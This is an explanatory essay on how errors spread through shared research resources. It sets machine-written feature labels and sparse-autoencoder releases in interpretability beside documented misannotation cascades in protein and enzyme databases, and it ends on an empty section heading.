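# How errors spread through shared interpretability artifacts: what genomics shows

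## What researchers share and how an error can travel

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes internally. The material they work with is expensive to produce, so groups share it online. These artifacts, meaning research products that others reuse, include catalogues of the patterns a network has learned, short descriptions of those patterns and sets of tagged examples. Biologists have shared descriptions of gene and protein sequences in this way for over thirty years, and have measured how wrong descriptions arise, how long they last and how people correct them. Interpretability researchers have had large public artifacts only since about 2024 and know much less about the errors in them.

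### A feature page

Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, gives each catalogued pattern, or feature, a page. The page shows the passages of text on which the feature was most active, the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) on which it is active, and the next tokens it makes more or less likely. One or more labels above this information briefly describe what the feature responds to or does. A language model usually writes these labels.

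Feature 2878 in one catalogue for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, has three labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini wrote "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "numbers and separators". The page lists the labelling method and the model beside each label, and shows "No Scores" below it. The labels overlap a little, but a researcher who believed the first would plan a different experiment from one who believed the last. On another page, two models' labels for a feature of the older GPT-2 Small both describe software bug fixes, which fits the tokens that the feature promotes ("fixes", "fix", "workaround"). Some Neuronpedia pages have no label at all.

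The labelling model receives only a small sample of evidence. The page for feature 2878 shows two labelling methods. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page describes the newer one, which gives the model the 24 tokens around each peak of activity and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes. Labels can be published without anyone reading them first. For one feature of the larger Gemma 3 27B, the stored label is several hundred words of the labelling model's working notes, which break off before reaching a description.

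If a label has a score, the score comes from a further test. In a method from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a language model predicts from the label whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the score is the average of the model's accuracy on active cases and its accuracy on inactive cases, with 100 passages of each kind, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

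Machines do this work because no group could pay people to read 1.5 million features. EleutherAI estimated that labelling that many features of GPT-2 would cost about 1,300 US dollars with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly 200,000 with earlier methods.

### Activations, dictionaries and datasets

When a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers. These numbers are activations. In Gemma 2 2B the list has 2,304 entries, and a single entry seldom stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large set. In the plain form that He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, set out, training minimises

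$$L(x)=\lVert x-(W_{dec}\,f(x)+b_{dec})\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1,\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc})$$

Here x is the list of activations. The encoder, on the right, computes f(x), the strength of every feature, with negative values set to zero. The decoder multiplies those strengths by W_dec and adds b_dec to rebuild x. The first term of L is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the strengths, and λ sets its weight. Other designs change the penalty. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength, and give each feature a threshold below which it counts as zero.

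Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and that direction is the feature. The full set of columns is a feature dictionary, which is specific to one place in one model. The dictionary containing feature 2878 has 16,384 columns.

Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. Training produces numbered directions, and the labels describing them are added later. A dictionary's labels can therefore be accurate or inaccurate however well or poorly it reconstructs the model. Researchers also have no agreed test that a dictionary must pass before release. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues wrote the same in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

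An activation dataset contains activations, or the texts that produce them, often with a label on each item such as "honest" or "deceptive". Researchers use these datasets to train probes, which are simple classifiers that use activations to detect a property of the input or of the model's state. Sharing the texts takes much less storage than sharing the activations. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that for Gemma 2 9B, the activations at a single place in the model over 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes.

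### Where the artifacts are and how large they have grown

Users mostly download dictionaries from Hugging Face, a website that stores model files. SAELens, a free software library, downloads one from there with a single function call. Neuronpedia adds web pages, labels and search. It made its code open source in March 2025, with 4 terabytes of data. By autumn 2026 it offered more than 5 terabytes, a search over 50 million features and other directions, and material on about 40 models. Anyone can download the labels in bulk.

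The best-known family is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Few university groups could repeat that, and Lieberum and colleagues say they published the SAEs because training them is expensive. Llama Scope (He et al.), a suite of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, was likewise meant to spare others from training the same SAEs again.

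Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. It covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the base and chat versions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The announcement also says that researchers used the first release to study hallucination, recover secrets that a model knows, and train safer models. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) added 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models. A second Alibaba team has since announced another suite, for Qwen3 chat models. Its paper, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes such large releases as "shared research infrastructure".

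### Sequences, annotations and two kinds of database

Genomics has had infrastructure of this sort for much longer. A DNA sequence is a string in a four-letter alphabet. Some stretches, called genes, encode proteins, which are chains of amino acids. A protein's function is what it does in the cell, such as speeding up a particular chemical reaction. Machines read sequences far faster than laboratories can establish functions by experiment. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) reports that GenBank, the main American database, held over 2.5 billion sequences from 504,000 species in 2022.

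A sequence's annotation is the statement attached to it about what it is or does. Most annotations come from annotation transfer, in which software finds a similar sequence already in a database and copies its annotation to the new one. This works fairly well because similar sequences often do similar things. Goudey and colleagues point out that it assumes the existing annotation is right and the software has picked a suitable record to copy from. If the existing annotation is wrong, the new record is wrong too and can serve as a source for the next, which biologists call a misannotation cascade. A common error is overprediction, where an annotation is more specific than its evidence supports. For instance, a new protein may clearly belong to a family of enzymes, while its record names the exact reaction of one member.

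Evidence codes and provenance help users judge an annotation. An evidence code is a machine-readable tag for the kind of evidence that supports the annotation, such as an experiment or similarity alone. Provenance is the record of the annotation's source, method and version. Sequence databases often lack provenance, so a curator who finds an error cannot easily trace its origin or find the entries that inherited it.

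The databases also differ in who may change them. GenBank and its European and Japanese partners are archives. They keep what submitters wrote, including duplicates, and only the submitter can correct a record. RefSeq is a curated database whose staff select good sequences from the archives, merge duplicates, reannotate them with their own software, and can correct mistakes themselves. Swiss-Prot is a curated protein database in which experts check entries against published experiments. Its much larger companion, TrEMBL, is filled automatically. So one gene submitted to GenBank can lead to protein records in several databases, whose annotations may differ.

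Neuronpedia is more like an archive than like RefSeq. Visitors can have a model write a new label, which then appears beside the old ones. For example, the first neuron of GPT-2 Small has a label from GPT-4 Turbo about personal names and locations. It also has a newer label, which a visitor requested from GPT-5, about a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score to help readers choose between them.

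### Three ways for many results to be wrong together

An error in one artifact matters most when it reaches many results. This can happen when people copy a record into new records, when many people read the same central record, or when separate groups apply the same flawed method. Each route requires different evidence to establish and has a different remedy. It also matters whether someone has shown that an error spread, has shown only that it exists in a shared artifact, or has only pointed out that it could spread. Biologists have documented many errors that spread, while interpretability researchers have so far mostly shown only that errors exist in shared artifacts.

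To prove that an error spread by copying, a researcher has to show that the later record took its content from the earlier one and that the content is wrong. A record of where the content came from settles the first point. Without one, identical wording or an identical mistake can serve as evidence, since two people rarely make the same odd mistake independently. The second point needs a check that does not rely on the copied record, ideally an experiment.

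Researchers do copy labels. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect concepts in a model or steer it towards them, took its concepts from labels downloaded from Neuronpedia in November 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini had written most of them. Later work, including *MetaSteer* (2026), has used the resulting datasets, Concept500 and the 16,000-concept Concept16K. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) also drew 20 concepts from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each.

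It is harder to say whether errors came along with the labels. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares features on the 500 concepts, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The Gemma Scope features that originally carried the labels averaged 0.755, while features picked with the help of training examples averaged 0.911. Many labels seem to describe some other feature better than the one they came from. This is fairly good evidence that a shared artifact contains imprecise labels, but weak evidence that they harmed later studies. The benchmark builds its examples from the text of the label, so a method that never uses the original feature can still get a fair test. The comparison with the originally labelled features is the one at risk, because a bad label lowers the score of a dictionary that may be good.

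Correcting a shared artifact does not automatically correct the copies made from it. In November 2025 Neuronpedia announced in its post *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* that it had refreshed many Gemma Scope labels with a newer method. These included labels in three of the four dictionaries from which AxBench had taken its concepts a year earlier. *MetaSteer* was still using the AxBench datasets in September 2026.

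An error in Google's *Gemma Scope 2* documentation probably arose in a similar way. The Hugging Face page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model describes one folder as holding SAEs trained on the 270-million-parameter base model. Its sample code uses layer 12, which is one of the selected layers for the 270-million model (5, 9, 12 and 15) but not for the 4-billion one (9, 17, 22 and 29). Someone seems to have reused the smaller model's page as a template. The error is minor, and there is no sign that it misled anyone.

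**A central record.** An error can spread without being copied if everyone consults the same source. A wrong entry in the taxonomy database that supplies species names to the sequence databases would affect each user who looked it up. Convenience similarly concentrates use in interpretability. The loading example in the SAELens documentation fetches one particular Gemma Scope dictionary, marked "canonical", although Google DeepMind published several for the same place in the model. An error in a central record is easier to fix than one that has been copied, because a single correction reaches all future readers, but it doesn't correct results already published.

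To prove that a fault in a shared record affected several studies, researchers need to list the studies that used the same version of the record, then rerun some of them with the fault removed and see whether the results change. Neuronpedia's feature pages make the first step possible because they give the exact file behind each dictionary. If a paper says only that it used Gemma Scope, readers can't tell which of over 2,000 dictionaries it used.

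Groups that train their own dictionaries share no files, but they may still use the same training method. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the training procedure of the first Gemma Scope, and the Qwen3 suite from He and colleagues at Alibaba also follows it, down to the value of one technical setting. A weakness in that procedure could appear in all three, so their agreement would be poor evidence that any of them was right. Labels that different models write from the same instructions could also share an error, and their agreement would be poor evidence for the same reason.

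Researchers can find such an error by testing artifacts from many makers for the same fault, with the same measure, and checking whether the fault goes away when the suspect step changes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a common test to 44 released SAEs from Google DeepMind, the Llama Scope team and OpenAI. The suspected problem is that a few very large activations distort the usual measure of reconstruction. The study therefore reports the total error beside a separate figure for the remaining content. The makers had already taken different precautions. Both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activations but doesn't specify the exact threshold, so its filtering is hard for an outsider to reproduce.

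## Enzyme functions copied between protein databases

Enzymes are a good place to look for copied errors because their annotations are exact. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction, and biochemists can test in the laboratory whether a given protein does so. They classify the reactions with a shared system of Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, each with four parts that run from general to specific. The first part gives the broad type of reaction, and the fourth usually identifies the substrate, the molecule the enzyme acts on. An annotation can therefore be right in its first three parts and wrong in the last.

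### A check on 37 enzyme families

Laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of the proteins in the databases, so Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, concentrated on enzymes that biochemists already understood well. They took 37 families in six superfamilies from the Structure-Function Linkage Database, a small collection that experts curate by hand. The proteins in a family are related and carry out the same reaction by the same mechanism. A superfamily is a larger group of families that share some of their chemistry but carry out different reactions. For each of the 37 families, researchers had worked out by experiment which amino acids the reaction needs.

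In February 2006 the team downloaded four protein databases. GenBank's non-redundant protein collection (NR) and TrEMBL were large and mostly automatic. The team included KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, to see whether errors had reached a secondary resource, and Swiss-Prot, where experts check the entries, for comparison. They searched for entries whose annotation named one of the 37 functions. After removing fragments and entries with vague wording such as "-like" or "homolog", they had 7,255 sequences. They kept entries with qualifiers such as "putative" or "probable" but ignored the qualifiers, because these have no fixed meaning. This rule is strict, since a submitter who wrote "putative" had expressed some doubt.

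Each sequence then had to pass four tests in order. Three used a hidden Markov model, which here is a statistical profile of a group of related sequences. The model scores how well any new sequence fits the group.

1. The sequence must fit the profile of the right superfamily. If it doesn't, it is probably unrelated to the enzyme whose name it carries.
2. It must fit the profile of the particular family. A sequence that fits only the superfamily could carry out any of several reactions.
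3. It must have the amino acids that the reaction needs. The team checked apparent gaps by hand and accepted substitutions that might still work.
4. It must score above the family's "trusted cutoff", which is the lowest score of any protein known to belong to the family.

A sequence that failed any test counted as wrong, with a code for the type of failure.

The fourth test is the easiest to dispute, because a real family member that is more unusual than any known one would fail it. Even so, the verdicts seem reliable. When the team repeated the NR analysis with two looser cutoffs, the error rates fell somewhat, but most of the sequences still failed. The team also searched the literature for experiments that contradicted its verdicts and found them for only six of 1,155 sequences. The four tests had correctly classified 26 of the 27 proteins that other laboratories had meanwhile characterised.

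The error rates were much higher than earlier studies had suggested. Superfamily averages in the automated databases ranged from about 5% to 63%. About a quarter of the entries were wrong in the enolase superfamily, and more than 60% were wrong in the haloacid dehalogenase superfamily. Ten of the 37 families had an error rate above 80% in at least one database. Swiss-Prot had far lower error rates, averaging zero or nearly zero in four of the six superfamilies, though its rates were high in a few families. For instance, it listed a soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I, although a published experiment had already shown that the protein was a glutathione transferase and had identified a different soybean gene as the real glyoxalase I.

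NR, TrEMBL and KEGG mostly had similar error rates, such as 24%, 22% and 22% in the enolase superfamily. This is unsurprising, because many of the same sequences appear in all three with the same annotations.

Overprediction, meaning failure of the second or fourth test, accounted for 85% of the errors in NR. Most overpredicted annotations gave the right general kind of enzyme but the wrong reaction. Overprediction is hard to notice because a quick check of the protein's general type will seem to confirm the annotation. The other 15% of the errors were in sequences that either had no sign of belonging to the superfamily or lacked an amino acid that the reaction needs.

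Annotation transfer explains much of this, because the software copies the exact reaction of the closest match even when the evidence supports only the superfamily. Schnoes and colleagues recommended annotating only the superfamily in such cases, though they accepted that this would make many annotations much less informative. They also wanted a separate similarity threshold for each family. They looked for a simple way to predict which families had many errors, but neither a family's size nor the diversity of its sequences correlated with its error rate.

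These percentages don't apply to proteins in general, because the team chose superfamilies that contain several different reactions, which are harder to annotate than most groups of proteins. Even so, the earlier estimates were probably too low. Two of them, which put the error rate at 8% or more, came from comparing different groups' annotations of the same small genomes. That method misses every case in which the groups made the same mistake.

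The error rate was also rising. Almost none of the NR sequences submitted in 1993 were misannotated, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. A misannotation cascade would produce a rise like this, but software could also have made new mistakes as genome projects submitted more and more proteins that nobody had studied.

### Twelve records with the same wrong name

One example in the study looks very much like copying. NR record 17987990 was annotated as "mandelate racemase", an enzyme in the enolase superfamily that converts the small molecule mandelate into its mirror image. The sequence fitted the superfamily but did not fit the mandelate racemase profile at all. It fitted the profile of another family, fuconate dehydratase, which removes water from a sugar acid. It scored above that family's trusted cutoff and had all the amino acids needed for the dehydratase reaction. A map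 of sequence similarities also placed it among the fuconate dehydratases, well away from two experimentally confirmed mandelate racemases.

Schnoes and colleagues then used this sequence to search the rest of NR. They found 11 other records with nearly the same sequence and the same wrong name. The expected number of matches this close by chance was 10⁻¹⁵⁰ or less. They concluded that the error had probably spread from one record to others. Of all the mandelate racemase entries in NR, 90% failed the tests.

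The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence doesn't prove it. NR records don't show how a sequence got its annotation, so nobody can show that any of the 12 got its name from another. The close match between the sequences isn't evidence of copying, because related species have similar proteins whether or not anyone copies an annotation. The only evidence of copying is the shared wrong name, but "mandelate racemase" is a standard term. Several submitters could have made the same mistake independently by using similar software to compare their proteins with the same genuine mandelate racemase.

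A shared reference work could also have caused it. Pfam, a database of protein domains (the structural units of proteins), has two models called "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" that cover many enzymes of the enolase superfamily with different functions. Schnoes and colleagues found entries in NR, TrEMBL and KEGG that used this name as an annotation without mentioning Pfam. The name seems to describe one enzyme that carries out both reactions, but no such enzyme exists in the superfamily. The team did not count these entries as errors. An annotator could get "mandelate racemase" by shortening the name, without looking at any other protein record. There is no evidence that this happened to the 12 records, but nothing in them rules it out.

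The team also mapped all its NR sequences by similarity, adding them year by year. Isolated proteins with wrong annotations in the early years often later gained close neighbours with the same wrong annotations. Schnoes and colleagues suggested that these errors may have been copied from a single early mistake. Together with the rising error rate and the 12 records, this is good circumstantial evidence that errors spread, though the study did not trace any copy from source to destination.

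The evidence that the errors lasted is much firmer. The team took a random sample of 111 of the 1,112 NR sequences that had failed and looked them up again some time after the 2006 download. The annotations of 107 (96%) had not changed. Three now had the correct function, and one no longer had a functional annotation. The errors lasted mainly because NR is partly an archive, where usually only the submitter can correct an annotation.

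### Testing one enzyme class in the laboratory

Schnoes and colleagues could study only enzymes for which plenty of experiments already existed. For *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021), Rembeza and Engqvist chose a less well-studied class and did the experiments themselves. By then TrEMBL had nearly 185 million entries, while Swiss-Prot, whose entries are reviewed by experts, had only about 0.3% as many.

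The class was EC 1.1.3.15, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases. These enzymes transfer electrons from small acids such as glycolate and lactate to oxygen, which produces hydrogen peroxide. The list of members came from BRENDA, a large enzyme database. BRENDA's curators extract experimental results from the literature by hand, but most of the list consisted of predicted annotations imported from UniProt, which contains Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL.

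The 2017 version of BRENDA listed 1,058 distinct sequences in the class, and the list looked doubtful even before any experiment. Only 17 had experimental evidence. Of those, 14 came from eukaryotes (organisms such as plants, animals and fungi), while more than 90% of the whole class came from bacteria. About 79% of the sequences shared less than 25% of their amino acids with the nearest characterised member, and only 22.5% had the domain that all known enzymes of this class have.

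Rembeza and Engqvist selected 122 sequences to cover this variety, at each step adding the one that contributed the most new information. They had the genes synthesised and put them into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which made the proteins. Of the 122 proteins, 65 dissolved properly and could be tested. The researchers tested each of these with six different acids, using a dye that reveals hydrogen peroxide.

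Of the 65 proteins, 24 had the expected domain, and 14 of these were active. Eight of the ten inactive ones lacked at least one of seven amino acids thought to be necessary for the reaction. The other 41 proteins lacked the domain. Six of them reacted with only one of the acids, L-2-hydroxyglutarate, whereas genuine members of the class usually react with several. The remaining 35 were inactive or showed no consistent pattern.

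An inactive protein is weak evidence of a wrong annotation, because it may have folded badly in the test. So the researchers also looked for other activities in these proteins and confirmed four, all dehydrogenase reactions, in which the electrons go to something other than oxygen. They then measured four of the proteins with both kinds of electron acceptor. These proteins worked 50 to 100 times faster as dehydrogenases, so the peroxide from the first test came from a slight side activity. This is strong evidence that their EC number was wrong.

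Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the sequences in the class had the wrong annotation. This is the share that lacks the expected domain. They did not test most of the sequences, but extrapolated from 41 tested proteins that represent this group. The true share may be higher, because some sequences with the domain also have features of neighbouring enzyme classes.

By the 2019 version, the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, but 11 fewer had the expected domain. All of the growth came from sequences without that domain, and the estimated share of wrong annotations rose to 87%. The group that includes proteins identified in the tests as glycerol-3-phosphate dehydrogenases grew from 24 sequences to 220, and the group containing the L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenases grew from 379 to 650.

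This is better evidence of spreading than the mandelate racemase records. Those 12 proteins belonged to the same superfamily as the real enzyme, so software might have matched each of them to it separately. Here the groups without the domain share on average less than 16% of their amino acids with the genuine oxidases, about as much as two randomly chosen members of the class share. Comparison with a genuine oxidase is therefore very unlikely to have added hundreds of new members. The new members closely resemble sequences that already had the wrong annotation, and Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that the old errors had passed to them. It is unclear whether software copied the annotation from individual records or applied a rule that someone had built from them.

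The researchers could only guess how the errors began. The scientists who discovered L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase mistakenly described it as an oxidase, which gave it the wrong EC number, and similar proteins may then have received the same number. The errors in some of the other groups may have started with *E. coli* genes that biologists once thought encoded a glycolate oxidase, whose class was later merged into EC 1.1.3.15. If so, the original mistakes came from an experiment and from a revision of the classification, and an "experimental" evidence code would not have helped anyone spot the first one.

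Most of the wrong annotations in this class named an enzyme to which the protein was not even distantly related. Only 3% of the sequences in the earlier study by Schnoes and colleagues had this type of error. Overprediction is common, but its share of the errors varies among enzymes.

To see whether the class was unusual, Rembeza and Engqvist compared about 5.3 million representative sequences from all of BRENDA with the characterised members of their classes. Of these sequences, 17.8% shared less than 25% of their amino acids with the nearest characterised member, and 18.1% did not have the same domains. Low similarity was also common in well-studied industrial enzymes such as lipases, which are used in detergents. BRENDA and Swiss-Prot listed 141 characterised lipases, but 54.7% of the sequences in the lipase class shared less than 25% of their amino acids with the nearest one.

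Some of these suspect sequences will turn out to be correctly annotated. An EC number describes a reaction, so unrelated proteins that carry out the same reaction rightly share a number. Also, neither database records every published experiment. Rembeza and Engqvist searched the literature and found articles reporting the same activities in relatives of all four proteins they had characterised in detail. Only one of those articles had led UniProt to change an annotation.

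### A model trained on the database

Annotations can also spread through machine learning. A model trained on existing entries learns to reproduce their annotations for new sequences, and users can't tell from a prediction which entries led to it.

*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model, DeepECtransformer. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict an EC number from a protein's amino acid sequence. The team took 22 million enzyme sequences, covering 2,802 EC numbers, from the April 2018 release of UniProt and randomly assigned 80% to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to testing. If the network found no EC number, the system looked for a similar enzyme in Swiss-Prot and used that enzyme's number.

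On the test sequences, the model reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. This score combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true answers that the model finds. When rare EC numbers counted as much as common ones, the score was 0.81. But the test answers came from the same database as the training answers, and software had written most of them. If a group of related proteins shared a wrong annotation, a random split would put some of them in the training set and some in the test set, and the model would score well by repeating the error.

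A trained model can also correct errors in a database. UniProt listed a protein from the alga *Botryococcus braunii* as a lactate dehydrogenase, but DeepECtransformer predicted that it was a malate dehydrogenase. Kim and colleagues made the protein and confirmed the prediction. This can work when the similar training examples are mostly right and outweigh the few wrong ones. In a class like EC 1.1.3.15, where most of the annotations are wrong, the same process would tend to reproduce the error.

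Kim and colleagues then ran the model on 1,569 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins, and it predicted EC numbers for 464 of them. For laboratory tests, they randomly chose three that were likely to be soluble and for which their older tool had not made a complete prediction. All three, YgfF, YciO and YjdM, showed the predicted activity. The team also ran the model on 128 million protein sequences from 70,600 genomes, so any systematic error could affect a very large number of annotations.

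### The recheck of the *E. coli* predictions

The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard happened to have studied one of the three test proteins, YciO, more than a decade earlier and knew that it did not have the predicted function (Thomas, 2025, *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*).

The model had predicted that YciO does the same job as TsaC, an enzyme that carries out the first step in chemically modifying transfer RNA, one of the molecules cells use to build proteins. YciO and TsaC are paralogs, meaning that their genes descend from copies of a single ancestral gene. Paralogs often keep similar sequences while one of them takes on a new function. *E. coli* can't live without TsaC even if it makes extra YciO, so YciO can't be doing TsaC's job in the cell.

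The laboratory result was real but misleading. Kim and colleagues had found YciO more active than the equivalent enzyme in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, using published values for that enzyme. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC under similar conditions and found it about 20,000 times slower. Such weak activity may be left over from the enzymes' common ancestor.

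Kim and colleagues had also found that the parts of the YciO sequence their network weighted most heavily matched a known signature of the TsaC enzyme family. They took this as a sign that the network had identified the functional regions. But YciO has kept most of TsaC's active site, so a match there cannot distinguish the two proteins. YciO differs from TsaC in having a positively charged patch on its surface. This patch, and the genes that usually lie next to *yciO*, suggest a role connected with a different kind of RNA.

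The discovery led de Crécy-Lagard's team to check 453 of the *E. coli* predictions one by one. They compared each with UniProt and other databases, and searched the literature for articles about the protein or its relatives. They counted a prediction as wrong if, for example, the literature reported a different function for the protein or *E. coli* does not carry out the reaction.

| Verdict on the prediction | Number |
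|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the UniProt entry | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: confused with a paralog | 42 |
| Wrong: other conflict with published evidence | 77 |
| Wrong: same EC number repeated across unrelated proteins | 126 |

Of the predictions, 245 (54%) conflicted with the evidence, and only three were both correct and new to UniProt. Among the proteins Kim and colleagues had tested in the laboratory, the predictions held up for YgfF but not for YciO, and remained uncertain for YjdM. YjdM showed the predicted activity in the test tube, but in most species its gene is not near the genes it would have to work with.

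Knowledge about the rest of the cell exposed many of the errors. The model labelled the protein YjhQ as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, but *E. coli* doesn't produce mycothiol and lacks the other genes it would need. The model also gave the protein YrhB a function that the enzyme QueD already performs. *E. coli* loses that activity when QueD is disabled, so YrhB can't be supplying it. The evidence against the 126 repetitions is less direct and comes mainly from each protein's family, but the examples are convincing. Twelve proteins received the EC number for histidine kinases, which bacteria use to sense their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles a histidine kinase, and eight have other experimentally confirmed functions.

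### Which failures came from the training data

The clearest problem with the training data was that it apparently already included many of the answers. For 121 proteins, the model's prediction exactly matched the EC number in UniProt's August 2024 release, and 87% of those numbers were already in the version that supplied the training data. These predictions were correct, but they don't show whether the model can work out the function of a protein that nobody has annotated.

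De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspected that the training data also caused the repetitions. Some EC numbers are far more common in the database than others, and a model that detects nothing informative in a sequence may predict a common one. The team's estimates of how much each amino acid contributed to a prediction support this explanation. Correct predictions depended heavily on a few positions, often in the part of the protein where the reaction takes place, while hardly any position stood out in the wrong ones. This kind of failure can happen even if every annotation in the training data is correct.

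YciO is the most likely case of an inherited wrong annotation. Kim and colleagues reported that the training sequence most similar to YciO was already annotated with TsaC's function. The model repeated an existing mistake if that sequence was really another YciO, but made the usual error with paralogs on its own if the sequence was a TsaC. Neither team determined which happened, which would require checking that sequence and retraining the model without the suspect entries. Other failures, such as the mycothiol prediction, have more to do with missing information, because the model was given only amino acid sequences and no information about which other genes *E. coli* has.

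The recheck showed that hundreds of predictions were wrong but did not trace any of them to a wrong database entry. These predictions could now cause further errors. Thomas warns that wrong functions are entering databases such as UniProt, which later models will learn from. Thomas also notes that the original article had 22,000 views, while the preprint of the recheck received only a fraction of that attention.

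Kim and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print. *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review with two of the same authors, repeated the model's test scores. It did acknowledge that models trained this way can only assign functions that appear in their training data and do poorly on those with few examples.

In another recent dispute, the developers did reply, and their reply records how the error spread. A critic had challenged nine values in the training data for Seq2Topt, a model that predicts the temperature at which an enzyme works best. In *Response to "Addressing flaws in the Seq2Topt dataset"*, Qiu and Yang (2026) explained that the data came from a public repository, where two earlier groups had assembled them from BRENDA. They then checked the articles that BRENDA cited for the nine values. Six of the values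 did not appear in those articles. Two more did, but had been reported without measurements at lower temperatures to confirm them. Measurements supported only the remaining value, 13 °C for a bacterial enzyme.

In this case, wrong or unsupported values passed from a shared database through an intermediate dataset into a model's training data. A critic picked out the nine values, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in the whole dataset, and nobody has reported how much they changed the model's predictions. Qiu and Yang agreed that developers should check such data instead of just extracting them from established databases, and said that future versions of Seq2Topt would use a more carefully vetted dataset.

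## A copied misspelling and the lost trail of sources

The 12 "mandelate racemase" records were weak evidence of copying because the name they shared is a standard term. A shared misspelling is better evidence, and biologists have found one that appears in about a hundred protein records.

### Records with the word "Putaitve"

Annotators often put "putative" before a protein's name when they think it has some function but no experiment has confirmed it. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein records with the spelling "Putaitve". They compared the sequences using BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, and 62 of the 99 fell into eight families of related proteins. They concluded that software had copied the misspelled description along with the annotation. The misspelling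 changes nothing important, but it makes the copying visible.

Some of the 99 may be separate typing mistakes, but such mistakes don't depend on a protein's sequence, so they would not be expected to cluster in families of similar proteins. The number of copying steps is less clear. Six of the eight families came from a single genome project on the mould *Aspergillus fumigatus*. Such projects annotate thousands of genes at once, so one slip in a project file could have produced many of these records without any later annotator copying them.

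This should be one of the easiest errors in the databases to remove, since anyone can find it with a text search and see that it is wrong without doing an experiment. Yet Promponas and colleagues found only sporadic corrections. By 2022 many of the early records had the right spelling, but Goudey and colleagues still counted 83 misspelled records in GenBank and 46 in RefSeq. Subtracting these numbers from 99 would not give the number of repairs, because one protein can have a record in both databases and new copies may have appeared since 2015. The 46 in RefSeq are a little surprising, since its staff can correct records themselves, but perhaps nobody thought a typing error was worth the time.

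### Two wrong functions that spread

Promponas and colleagues also followed a more serious error, and the dates of the records make its path fairly clear. In May 2010 a database released a gene from the fungus *Metarhizium acridum* that seemed to encode a single protein made of Nup75, a component of the pores in the cell nucleus, followed by aconitase, an enzyme used in metabolism. No other record in the database had this combination. The team found no evidence in the gene-activity data or the raw sequence data that the two parts are really joined. Most likely, software had combined two separate genes while assembling the genome or predicting where its genes start and end.

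Four records from other fungi, submitted between November 2012 and April 2014, describe their proteins as aconitases. These proteins are ordinary relatives of Nup75 and don't resemble aconitase, so the name almost certainly came from the fused record or a copy of it. An annotator who checked the 2010 record would have found a genuine aconitase sequence in it. The mistake was in the sequence, and the annotation became clearly wrong only when software transferred it to proteins without the aconitase part.

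*Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) describes another error, which spread from the database PIR-PSD to Swiss-Prot/TrEMBL, GenBank and RefSeq. Some proteins in PIR-PSD were wrongly named IMP dehydrogenase, an enzyme that cells need to make some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. They were given the name because they resembled another sequence. Some of them lacked the part that defines IMP dehydrogenase but had CBS domains, structural units that IMP dehydrogenases also commonly contain. A similarity search could therefore have matched the CBS domains rather than the defining part. By the time anyone noticed, correcting the PIR-PSD entries alone would have left the error in the other databases.

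### Sentences that outlived their source

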